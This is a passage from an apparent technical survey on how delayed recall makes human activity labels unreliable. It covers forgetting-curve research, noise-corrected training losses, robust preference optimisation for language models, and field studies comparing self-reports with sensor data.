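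Nobody in these experiments had to remember anything for long, since the typical participant finished in just under five minutes, including the time spent seeing the outcome. The results therefore support showing people consequences before they judge, but the experiments didn't test what happens when people must wait days to see them.

### Ratings from two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people install a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations. When they later opened an email on a similar topic, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel, the extension showed them the original conversation and asked them to rate it again. Over two weeks, it collected 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the first and second.

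Trust changed in 40 of the pairs and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 pairs and fell in 20 of those. Some participants had learned something new in the meantime. One had relied on a chatbot's answer when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and a colleague then pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Others raised their ratings, including a student who had since read several papers on the topic.

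This is weak evidence that the later ratings were better. The fall in trust was the only significant result among five measures, with a p-value of 0.045, so it could easily be due to chance. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. All 29 changes in the clarity ratings were downward, although the text hadn't changed. People may have found unclear passages when they tried to follow the advice, or they may have become harsher. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known.

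### When to ask

Waiting gives the labeller more knowledge of outcomes and less memory of details. If a good label needs both, there is a best time to ask, and a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose the chance of remembering the details after t days is exp(−t/s), as in the usual formula, and the chance that the outcome has become visible is 1 − exp(−t/u), where u is the average time it takes. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is highest at

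t = u × ln(1 + s/u)

The table assumes that outcomes take one day on average.

| Memory strength (s) | Best time to ask | Chance of having both |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 10 hours | 15% |
| 2 days | 26 hours | 38% |
| 10 days | 58 hours | 72% |

A labeller who forgets quickly is unlikely to give a good label even when asked at the best time. A better memory raises the chance of a good label far more than careful timing could, and it makes a longer wait worthwhile. A record of the event has much the same effect, which is why Gebreegziabher and colleagues show people the original conversation, and why a graph of the day's movements can help people label their activities. With a complete record, labellers lose no detail by waiting, and the only remaining drawback is that the label arrives later. Software judges can routinely work from such records. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*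 (2026), a program called a hindsight teacher evaluates an agent's recorded action using both the original task and the action's consequences.

However, consulting a record doesn't remove a labeller's knowledge of the outcome. A doctor who knows that a patient later developed a tumour may see it in an old scan that looked normal to everyone at the time. The later answer is better if the label is meant to describe the patient's condition, but if it is meant to describe what was visible in the scan, the doctor should give it before learning the outcome.

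When an event's details and its result both matter, the algorithm can ask about the details while they are fresh and about the result once it is known. That uses two questions per event, so a phone limited to 20 questions could cover only ten events.

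## The view that training can correct for unreliable labels

Choosing better questions, or better times to ask them, reduces wrong answers but doesn't eliminate them. Researchers who study label noise statistically work with whatever answers they get. If they know how often a labeller is wrong, they can adjust the training so that, with enough labels, the model learns what it would have learned from correct ones.

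### Building the error rate into the loss

During training, a model tries to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the recorded label. For problems with two categories, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace this number with a corrected loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − q) × loss(recorded label) − p × loss(other label)] / (1 − p − q)

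If the recorded label is A, p is the probability that the labeller mislabels an item whose true category is A, and q is the same probability for items of the other category.

Suppose the phone's owner mislabels walking as cycling 20% of the time, and cycling as walking equally often, and the model gives a stretch of data a 90% probability of being walking. The usual logarithmic loss is 0.105 if the label is "walking" and 2.303 if it is "cycling". The corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. If the owner really was walking, they will say so 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the same as the uncorrected loss for a correct label.

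The averages match for every prediction the model could make, so the errors cancel out with enough data. But the gap between the two possible losses has grown from 2.2 to 3.7, so the loss from any single label is noisier. The correction also removes the lower limit on the logarithmic loss, so a flexible model can keep reducing the loss by memorising every label, including the wrong ones.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the method by flipping 40% of the labels in each category. On artificial data with two clearly separated groups, the model reached 98.5% accuracy. On real datasets with a few hundred items, it often did little better than always guessing the more common category. For example, its accuracy on a heart-disease dataset was 83% with 20% of the labels wrong but 57% with 40% wrong, and constant guessing would get about 56%.

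The correction can also handle errors that favour one category. Suppose the owner records 30% of bicycle rides as walks but never the reverse. A stretch of data with a 60% chance of being a ride will get the label "cycling" only 42% of the time, so an ordinary model will classify it as a walk. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the labels fixes this. Here, each "cycling" label should count 0.65 and each "walking" label 0.35, which puts cycling ahead by 0.27 to 0.20.

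### A separate table for every label

With more than two categories, it also matters which wrong label people choose. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, use a table of confusion probabilities, with true categories as rows and recorded categories as columns. Their backward correction multiplies the losses for all the possible labels by the inverse of this table, which for two categories gives Natarajan and colleagues' formula. Their forward correction multiplies the model's predictions by the table to predict what the labeller will record.

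A forgetting curve can supply the table. If a labeller remembers with probability R and otherwise picks one of K categories at random, the recorded label is correct with probability R + (1 − R)/K, and each wrong label has probability (1 − R)/K. Patrini and colleagues used one table for a whole dataset, but because R depends on the delay, each label can have its own. The forward-corrected loss then becomes

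loss = −log(R × m + (1 − R)/K)

where m is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If R is 1, this is the ordinary loss. If R is 0, the loss is the same whatever the model predicts, so the label has no influence. In between, the correction multiplies the label's influence on the model by

R × m / (R × m + (1 − R)/K)

This is the probability that the labeller remembered, given the label and the model's prediction. The table uses six activities, a memory strength of half a day and the same three delays as the EMMA example.

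| Delay (days) | Chance that the label is correct | Influence if the model gives it 50% | Influence if the model gives it 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 93% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 78% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 56% | 5% |

An old label therefore loses most of its influence when it contradicts the model. This helps if the model is right, but early in training the model is often wrong, and the correction then weakens the labels that could fix its errors. Still, a label for a nearly forgotten event could do little damage, so the correction might prevent the drop in accuracy that EMMA showed with a budget of 200 questions, when it trained on every answer at full weight.

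In Patrini and colleagues' experiments, the correction worked very well against errors that followed a pattern, provided the network was given the true table of error rates. They relabelled 60% of handwritten sevens as ones, 60% of threes as eights, and so on. An ordinary network reached 53.0% accuracy, while one using forward correction with the true table reached 97.3%. With a table estimated from the noisy labels, the corrected network reached only 64.9%.

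When they instead spread 20% of errors evenly over all the wrong digits, the correction improved accuracy only from 96.9% to 97.3%. Labellers who forget and then guess produce errors spread evenly like this, so a single table for all labels would add little. Most of the benefit would have to come from knowing which labels are fresh.

The gain was also small with real errors. On a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels, forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, whereas a network trained on 50,000 checked labels reached 75.2%. Training on the unreliable labels with correction and then on the checked ones gave 80.4%.

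### The price in labels

Even with the right correction, noisy labels are worth less than correct ones. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the cost for two categories with a simple identity. If a labeller flips each label with probability e, a rule that is wrong about a share r of the items will disagree with this share of the labels:

disagreement = e + r × (1 − 2e)

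Suppose an algorithm has to distinguish a perfect rule from one that is wrong about 10% of items. If all the labels are correct, the perfect rule disagrees with 0% of them and the other rule with 10%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the figures are 10% and 18%, and if 30% are wrong, they are 30% and 34%. The perfect rule disagrees with fewer labels in each case, but the gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as much data, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

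| Share of wrong labels | Labels needed, relative to correct ones |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

A fresh label with a 10% chance of error is therefore worth about four stale ones with a 30% chance. The table also helps explain Natarajan and colleagues' poor result on heart disease. With 40% of the labels wrong, the 270 items in that dataset would be worth about 11 correctly labelled ones, even if the researchers had used them all for training.

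The full theorem covers an algorithm that chooses among N candidate rules, one of which is perfect, by picking the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. To get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2 × ln(2N/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2e)²)

labels, where e is the error rate or an upper bound on it. With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3,300 labels at 10% error and 13,200 at 30%. These numbers are guarantees for the worst case, and many real tasks need far fewer. But no cleverer algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², since *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains a lower limit with the same factor that applies even to quantum computers.

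The calculation assumes two categories and independent errors. The error rate can vary between items, as long as it stays below a known limit that is less than one half.

If a labeller remembers the answer with probability R and otherwise guesses between two categories, the error rate e is (1 − R)/2. Then 1 − 2e equals R, and a label's value is proportional to R². With a memory strength of half a day, the owner's error rate reaches 10% after 2.7 hours and 30% after 11 hours. A label loses half its value about every four hours, while R halves about every eight.

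In the earlier example, EMMA would select the evening item if it multiplied entropy by R² instead of R. The evening item would score 0.34, the afternoon item 0.24 and the morning item 0.09.

### New items, repeat labels or fresher questions

The same formula gives a rough way to compare uses of a query budget. The last column of the table is the number of labelled items multiplied by (1 − 2e)².

| Use of the budget | Error rate of the final labels | Worth in correct labels |
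|---|---|---|
| 100 questions about 100 old events | 30% | 16 |
| 99 questions about 33 old events, with a majority vote of three independent answers | 22% | 11 |
| 25 questions about recent events | 10% | 16 |
| 100 questions about recent events | 10% | 64 |

Asking about 25 recent events is as useful as asking about 100 old ones, but it may interrupt people more. Herde and colleagues define the best sequence of questions as the one that minimises the burden of labelling plus the harm from the model's later mistakes. By that standard, a question about a recent event is better as long as it is less of a burden than four questions about old events. This comparison assumes that all events are equally useful, but a phone that asked only about the evening would collect no labels for how its owner travels to work.

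Repeat labels come last in the table because second and third answers about an event add less than answers about new events would. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes that when items are cheap and labels are expensive, labelling many items once is better than labelling a few items several times, provided the labellers are good enough.

Other experiments favour some relabelling, mainly because they let the algorithm choose which labels to check. *ActiveLab* (2023) simulated labellers for a robot-navigation dataset and compared an algorithm that asked only about new items with one that could also return to old ones. Returning to old items helped more when the labellers made more errors. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) also uses part of the labelling budget to check examples that are likely to have wrong labels. Taking a majority vote on every item, by contrast, wastes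 many questions on labels that were already right. Relabelling also makes more sense when few new items are left, for example when the phone has already asked about most of the day.

### Why a second answer may add nothing

A vote reduces errors only if the answers are independent. According to *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), asking the same expert again can be treated as the same as asking several annotators. This may be reasonable for a photograph, which the expert can look at again. It is a poor assumption for someone who has forgotten an event, because whatever made the first answer wrong will usually affect the second too.

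Suppose a phone prompts its owner three times to report whether they walked or cycled this morning. The owner remembers with probability 0.4 and otherwise guesses, so a single answer is right 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. Taking the majority of the three answers doesn't improve on this, because all three are right if the owner remembers, and the majority of three guesses is right half the time, the same as one guess.

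Treating these answers as independent would also make the phone too confident. One strategy in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) collects labels for an item until the combined confidence in them passes a threshold. Three matching independent answers, each with a 30% chance of error, would be right 93% of the time. Three matching answers from the forgetful owner would be right only 86% of the time, even if the owner guessed afresh each time. Most people would probably remember and repeat their first answer, which would keep the figure near 70%.

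Asking someone else would make the answers more independent, but a phone's owner may have been the only person who saw what happened. Labellers who make mistakes because they haven't seen a rare category for a long time are easier to help, since the post can be labelled again. A different labeller, or the same one after seeing some examples of the category, could give a useful second answer.

### Correcting preference labels

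Researchers have applied the same correction to language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without first training a separate model to predict people's ratings.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference label has the same probability e of being the wrong way round. Their robust loss is

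robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss(pair as labelled) − e × loss(pair reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

This is the earlier two-category formula with both error rates equal to e, and Natarajan worked on both papers. The researchers prove that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO with correct labels.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds the loss for the reversed pair, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. Suppose e is 0.4 and the model already gives the labelled preference a probability of 90%. Ordinary DPO pushes the model further in that direction with a weight of 0.1. Conservative DPO pushes it back with a weight of 0.3, while robust DPO pushes it forward with a weight of 2.1. Robust DPO pushes just as hard when the label is wrong, so it needs enough similar pairs for the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

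In one experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs. They flipped 40% of the labels at random and scored the model's reviews with a sentiment classifier. The reviews scored 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with ordinary DPO and correct labels. On a set of real conversations, with e set to 0.1, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

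The conditions of the film-review test favoured the method. The researchers knew the flip rate, made the errors independent of the content and left out pairs of reviews with almost the same score. People judging real answers probably make mistakes more often on close pairs than on obvious ones.

### Labellers who improve with practice

Robust DPO assumes that labellers never get better or worse. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) study people who learn what they like over time. They treat this as a dueling bandit problem, in which a system, such as a film recommender, shows a user two options at a time and is told only which one the user picks.

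In the model, the user compares how much they value the two options, but a distortion c shifts the comparison:

probability of choosing a over b = σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + c)

Here μ is the true value of an option to the user, and σ turns the difference into a probability. At step t, the distortion can point in any direction, but its size is at most a constant times t^(ρ − 1). The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means the user improves faster.

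Cheng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret (the total loss compared with always showing the best option) that grows more slowly than

d × max(√T, T^ρ)

where T is the number of steps and d is the number of features that describe an option. They also give an algorithm that matches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors, if it knows ρ. It takes smaller learning steps when ρ is high, so that early distortions don't lead it too far astray. The table leaves out d and the constants.

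| ρ | Distortion limit at step 10,000, relative to the first step | Growth of regret over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

If ρ is 0.5 or less, the user's early confusion doesn't change how fast regret grows. If ρ is 1, the user never improves, and the algorithm may never learn. The limit has the same form as earlier limits for an opponent who can spread the same total distortion over the steps in any way, so knowing that people improve may not make the problem any easier. Cheng and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because the earlier results concern somewhat different problems.

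Forgetting doesn't follow this pattern. If a phone asks every question ten hours late, its owner is as likely to get the hundredth answer wrong as the first, which corresponds to ρ = 1. The theory then guarantees nothing, because it allows for the worst possible distortions. A phone can still learn from random errors, since a guess only brings the probability of each answer closer to chance. Cheng and colleagues tested their algorithm only with simulated users, and its regret grew no faster than the theory predicts.

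If the algorithm isn't given ρ, its designer has to choose how much distortion it should tolerate. Cheng and colleagues prove that the more distortion their algorithm tolerates, the more slowly it learns from users who make no errors.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in language models. With correct labels, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, compared with 35.3% for the robust method DPO-PRO. With moderate noise, DPO-PRO had the higher win rate, at 63.9% compared with 45.0%. Choosing a robust method can therefore reduce performance considerably if the labels turn out to have few errors.

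### When error rates are uneven or unknown

Recent methods try to avoid assuming one known error rate for all labels. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a small set of checked labels to estimate separate error rates for each item. They then use Natarajan and colleagues' formula to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer.

They tested this on three datasets in which they had added errors at rates that varied between items. They measured the results with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. (This R² has nothing to do with retention.)

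| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all labels | A separate estimate for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

On UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, most of the improvement came from allowing the rates to differ, and on HelpSteer nearly half did. This supports giving each label its own table based on its delay, provided the delay predicts errors. But Pan and colleagues had correct labels for 5% of their data, which a phone's owner could rarely supply. The method also works only with ratings of single answers, not with comparisons.

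*PORT* (2026) describes several other methods for comparison data, which soften the labels, discard suspicious pairs or give them less weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each comparison while they train the language model. The model's win rate did not fall when the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO with unflipped labels. The unflipped labels may also have contained errors.

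This method doesn't require a known error rate, but its guarantee holds only if the first rough model points in the right direction. If most labellers make the same mistake, the first model will too, and the algorithm may then give low weights to the labellers who were right.

Someone may also flip labels deliberately to push a model towards particular behaviour. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against this by removing or down-weighting the K pairs that most influence training. Their guarantees hold only if the attacker has flipped no more than K labels, so the designer again needs an upper bound on the number of errors. The method may also discard honest labels that are unusual and informative.

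Training can still find the right rule when label errors lean one way. Diochnos shows that this is possible even if an opponent chooses which labels to flip, as long as chance decides which labels the opponent may change and each label has less than a 50% chance of being selected. But real labellers can be wrong about certain items nearly every time. If the phone's owner always remembers the shortest bicycle rides as walks, the error rate for those rides is 100%, even if the overall rate is only 5%, and a correction based on the overall rate won't fix those labels.

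## Do real labelling errors follow a forgetting curve?

Most of the methods for recall delay assume that people forget exponentially, but an exponential curve fits Ebbinghaus's results badly. Field studies, in which people labelled their daily activities while sensors recorded what they did, also suggest that much of the error has causes other than fading memory.

### What Ebbinghaus measured

In *Memory*, Ebbinghaus describes 163 tests he ran on himself in 1879 and 1880. In most of them he learned eight rows of 13 nonsense syllables, repeating each row until he could recite it twice without a mistake. He relearned the same rows 20 minutes to 31 days later and compared the two learning times. He measured retention by the percentage of time saved, which was 34% if the rows took 1,000 seconds to learn and 660 to relearn.

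He summarised the results in an equation:

b = 100k / ((log t)ᶜ + k), with k = 1.84 and c = 1.25

Here b is the percentage saved, and t is the time in minutes, counted from one minute before the end of learning. The logarithm is to base 10. Ebbinghaus called the equation a shorthand for his own results and said he didn't know whether it would hold for anyone else.

Murre and Dros repeated the experiment with Dros, then aged 22, as the only subject. The table compares both sets of savings with Ebbinghaus's equation and two exponential curves, one through his one-hour result and the other through his one-day result.

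| Delay | Ebbinghaus | His equation | Exponential through one hour | Exponential through one day | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 57% | 76% | 98% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 47% | 44% | 96% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 34% | 0.06% | 67% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 30% | 0% | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 28% | 0% | 11% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

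An exponential curve that passes through 44% at one hour falls to about three parts in a billion after a day, but Ebbinghaus still saved a third of the work at that point. Choosing a larger memory strength doesn't help, because on the curve that passes through the one-day result, he would forget almost nothing in the first hour and nearly everything within a week. Murre and Dros also fitted a single exponential to the results of two German subjects from an earlier replication, and it fitted far worse than the other curves for all four people.

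Dros's figure at 31 days may be low because he learned all the lists for that delay near the beginning, when he was learning faster, which left less time to save when he relearned them. His savings at that delay were 9% when measured in time instead of repetitions. The two German subjects saved 20% and 26% after a month.

Dros and one German subject had higher savings after a day than after nine hours. Murre and Dros suspect that sleep strengthens memories, though their experiment can't show this. A curve that only falls can't reproduce this rise. If the rise also occurs in memory for everyday events, waiting until breakfast to ask people about the previous evening on their phones might not make their answers less accurate.

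Savings differ from the probability of a correct label, however, because a person may relearn a list quickly without being able to recite any of it beforehand. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that savings don't depend on how well someone learned the material at first, whereas the chance of recalling it does. When Dros tried to recite each row after a single rereading, his score declined much more slowly with delay than his savings did. The experiments give good reason to doubt the exponential shape, but the 34% in the table doesn't measure the reliability of a day-old label.

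### Exponential or power curves

The main rival to the exponential is the power curve:

R = a × t^(−α)

If forgetting is exponential, people lose the same fraction of what they still remember every hour. If it follows a power curve, they lose the same fraction each time the delay doubles, so forgetting keeps slowing down. Murre and Dros estimated α at 0.13 for Ebbinghaus's data, so each doubling of the delay removes about 9% of what remains.

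According to *Retroactive interference model of forgetting*, most studies have found power curves, generally with α above 0.1. In the results collected in the survey *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, however, logarithmic curves fitted best most often, linear curves also did well, and power curves did worse. An earlier survey by Rubin and Wenzel ranked power curves second, but it credited a curve for being among the ten best of 105, and power and logarithmic curves are so similar that both are usually in the top ten.

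The shape of the forgetting curve also seems to depend on the material. *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation* reports that forgetting is more likely to follow a power curve when people have learned something poorly and a straight line when they have learned it well. *Between the lines* found that a power curve best described how people forgot a story they had read, but some readers forgot little on the first day and a few did slightly better on the third. *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* found that a power curve fit its recognition tests better than an exponential curve, but predicted too much memory after 30 minutes and too little after 24 hours. The error at 24 hours is in the same direction as the rise in Dros's savings.

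Averaging across people may make some forgetting curves look like power curves. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* examined how people lose a remembered sense of balance. The power curve's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's when the researchers fitted each person's data separately, but the difference almost disappeared when they fitted all 921 measurements together.

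For example, suppose a phone owner's memories fade exponentially, half with a memory strength of 2 hours and half with a strength of 50 hours. Overall retention is then 66% after two hours, 41% after ten and 31% after a day. A single exponential that matches the first figure would predict less than 1% after a day.

A psychologist studying how one memory fades has to avoid this kind of averaging, but a phone usually can't because it has no information about which of its owner's memories fade quickly. It has to use the average chance of a correct answer over all the events it can't distinguish, and that average has a long tail even if each memory fades exponentially.

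### What a long tail changes

In the earlier EMMA example, with a memory strength of half a day, the algorithm asked about the afternoon event rather than the more informative morning one. With Ebbinghaus's equation in place of the exponential, retention would be 41% for the evening event, 35% for the afternoon and 32% for the morning. The scores would be 0.21, 0.28 and 0.32, so EMMA would ask about the morning event, as it would if it ignored memory.

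When the forgetting curve has a long tail, age matters little once an event is a few hours old. If α is 0.13, an event twice as old as another needs only 9% more entropy to get the same score. An algorithm that assumes exponential forgetting would drop old events too soon.

The steep start of the curve matters more. If a phone's owner waits three hours to answer two questions, one about an event six minutes ago and the other about an event ten hours ago, Ebbinghaus's equation lowers retention from 69% to 40% for the recent event but only from 34% to 33% for the old one. Exponential forgetting would reduce both by the same factor. If the owner forgets along a long-tailed curve, the phone should therefore put the question about the most recent event at the top of the screen, and the older ones can wait until evening.

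These numbers come from treating savings as retention, so they show only the direction of the effect. Its actual size depends on how people remember walking to a station, which is different from remembering syllables.

### How long did you sit today?

Klasnja, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Using Wearable Sensors and Real Time Inference to Understand Human Recall*, tested how well people remember the time they spend sitting and walking. On eight workdays, participants wore a waist sensor that recognised sitting with 96% accuracy and walking with 93%. Between one and 20 times a day, a phone prompted them to report how long they had sat and walked since the previous prompt. The analysis covered 18 people, each of whom tried all six prompting schedules.

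The table gives the average difference between a report and the sensor's measurement. The recordings lasted about 12 hours a day, which determines roughly how much time each report covered.

| Questions a day | Time covered by each report | Error for sitting | Share of the time covered | Error for walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 195 minutes | 27% | 71 minutes |
| 3 | 4 hours | 67 minutes | 28% | 21 minutes |
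| 5 | 2.4 hours | 55 minutes | 38% | 13 minutes |
| 8 | 1.5 hours | 31 minutes | 34% | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1 hour | 28 minutes | 46% | 24 minutes |
| 20 | 36 minutes | 14 minutes | 38% | 8 minutes |

Klasnja and colleagues conclude that people remember more accurately when asked more often, and they suggest five to eight questions a day to balance accuracy and annoyance. Participants found 20 a day significantly more annoying than any other schedule. They liked the hourly schedule because they knew when the next question was coming and what period it covered.

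But the table gives the error per report, and reports on shorter periods leave less room for error. As a share of the time covered, the errors for sitting didn't fall at all. This may be partly because only sitting for at least ten minutes counted, a rule that is awkward to apply when a question interrupts someone at their desk. Still, the study varied the length of the period along with the delay, so it can't show the shape of a forgetting curve.

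The study does give clear evidence of systematic error. On average, people underestimated their sitting on every schedule, by 170 minutes when asked once a day and by 5 minutes when asked 20 times. They underestimated walking by 23 minutes when asked once a day, but on the other schedules their average error was within 7 minutes in either direction. Forgetting alone doesn't explain why people underestimated sitting so much more than walking. Klasnja and colleagues suspect that people have little sense of how long they sit because nothing about it stands out.

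When participants were asked 12 questions a day, two people accounted for many of the errors in labelling walking. One was a waiter who couldn't respond during busy hours. The other taught tightrope walking, and the sensor didn't detect steps on the wire, so at least some of that "recall error" came from the sensor.

### Late answers and missing answers

A delay can make an answer wrong, and it can also change which moments people answer about. Schneider, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?*, could separate these effects because their 339 participants wore a motion sensor on the thigh all week. Five times a day, participants received a phone prompt about their physical activity and had up to 15 minutes to answer.

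Participants answered 81% of the 11,270 questions within a minute and 11% later, and they missed the remaining 8%. They were more likely to delay or miss a question when they were active. The chance of a delay was 9% if they took no steps in the minute of the question and 26% if they took 60 or more. When they delayed, they tended to answer once they had become less active.

Schneider and colleagues checked the reports against the sensor's record of the five minutes before the question. Late answers were mostly no more biased than prompt ones, though they overstated moderate exercise more. They also contained more random error. For time spent sitting or lying down, the correlation between report and sensor was 0.70 for prompt answers and 0.65 for late ones. For moderate exercise, late answers had no correlation with the sensor.

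We can roughly compare the figures for sitting with the two forgetting curves. If people who have forgotten give an unrelated answer, the correlation falls in proportion to retention, so a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 implies that about 93% of the memory survived the delay. An exponential with a memory strength of half a day would leave at least 98% after a delay of up to 15 minutes, while Ebbinghaus's equation would leave only 59% after the full 15 minutes. Memory for sitting seems to fall between the two, although most people who answer late may also differ from those who answer at once in ways unrelated to memory.

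Half of the participants described the previous two hours instead of the previous five minutes, and their late answers were hardly less accurate than their prompt ones. A delay of a few minutes matters less when the question covers a long period.

The larger problem for a labelling system could be that people answer late more often about some activities than others. A rule that discards late answers would lose about a quarter of the moments when people were walking briskly and under a tenth of those when they were still. The remaining labels would be slightly more accurate, but the training data would include too little movement. The wording of the question also matters. These participants had to report what they did before the prompt. If a phone instead asks "What are you doing now?" and accepts an answer ten minutes later, it may record a run as a rest on a bench.

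### Memory aids and false confidence

In the second week of Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven's study, participants could also label from a plot of their own movement data. According to the abstract, this plot raised the F1 score of the trained models by up to 8%. In the results section, however, that figure is the gap between the diary and labels made on the spot in the first week, before anyone had seen a plot.

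In the second week, models trained on labels from the plot averaged 89.0, compared with 90.1 for those trained on labels from the phone app. That is a good result for labels made in the evening, and they had far fewer gaps than the app's labels. But the plot helped mainly people who already knew how to read acceleration data. It made the model worse for two of the three participants without this experience, and one of them had apparently matched activities to the wrong parts of the graph.

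*A Context-Assisted, Semi-Automated Activity Recall Interface Allowing Uncertainty* (2025) describes ACAI, a phone app that gives people more familiar reminders: where they were, their steps and heart rate, and short reports they made during the day. It also suggests labels, which people can accept or correct, and lets them mark periods they are unsure about. The researchers built it because people can usually recall the order of their activities but not exactly when each began and ended.

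In a two-week study with 14 students, the researchers compared ACAI with two standard methods for recalling the previous day. They scored the labels by their agreement with a program that recognised postures from a thigh sensor.

| Activity | ACAI | Online questionnaire | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting or lying down | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Standing | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Walking or running | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
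| Overall | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

ACAI did best throughout, but even its labels for walking agreed poorly with the sensor. The reference program also made mistakes, with an F1 score of about 0.87 on its own test data. Participants used ACAI on the same day but had to recall the previous day for the other methods, so the shorter delay may explain some of its advantage.

The option to mark uncertainty did little to identify wrong labels. When the researchers counted only the periods participants marked as certain, overall agreement fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82, and agreement for walking rose only from 0.45 to 0.48. In a separate test with 11 students, people marked 44.1% of their labels as uncertain when they created them from scratch, but only 7.6% when the app suggested labels. The suggestions may have helped people remember, or may have made them confident in whatever the app guessed.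 The test had no correct answers to check the labels against, so the researchers could not distinguish between these explanations.

This matters for any system that shows people a model's prediction and trains on their reply. If the owner accepts a wrong prediction, the model is trained on its own mistake.

### What people get wrong

EMMA's simulated labeller picks its wrong answers at random, but people in the field studies much more often recorded the right activity with the wrong start or end time. Diary writers rounded their times, and ACAI allowed only five-minute blocks, so a walk from 16:35 to 16:43 was recorded as ending at 16:45.

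Such errors affect short activities most. If someone places a ten-minute walk five minutes too late, half of the walk gets the label of whatever came before it, and five minutes of the next activity are labelled as walking. The same shift affects only about 4% of a two-hour meeting. Rounding may go up or down by chance, but the wrong labels come from neighbouring activities, so they are not spread evenly over all categories. A commuter who always walks to the train will repeatedly confuse walking with riding the train.

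People also leave out things that seem too ordinary to mention. All of Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven's participants worked in offices, but only two ever used the label "desk work". For the others, hours at a desk went into the data as no activity. This isn't forgetting in Ebbinghaus's sense, and asking participants sooner might not have prevented it unless the question was specifically about sitting at a desk.

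Whether people forget a rare event depends on how much it stands out. Klasnja and colleagues note that novel events are easy to remember, while frequent, unremarkable ones are hard. A fall down the stairs is rare and memorable. Taking the bicycle instead of the bus one Tuesday is also rare, but a week later the person may not be able to tell that Tuesday from any other.

In such cases, people may report what they usually do. Klasnja and colleagues found that office workers reported their activities more accurately than people with other occupations, and suggest that regular schedules helped them. If so, some of their correct answers were good guesses about a typical day. The researchers had told participants to skip unusual days, when such guesses would be wrong.

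Suppose a phone's owner takes the bus on four mornings out of five and cycles on the fifth, and says "bus" whenever memory fails. With retention at 37%, every bus ride gets the right label, and so do 37% of the bicycle rides. Overall, 87% of the labels are correct, but 63% of the bicycle rides are labelled as bus rides, so a model trained on them would learn to classify cycling as riding a bus. Overall accuracy never drops below 80%, however long the delay before the owner is asked. A plot of accuracy against delay would therefore have a long tail, which readers might mistake for lasting memory.

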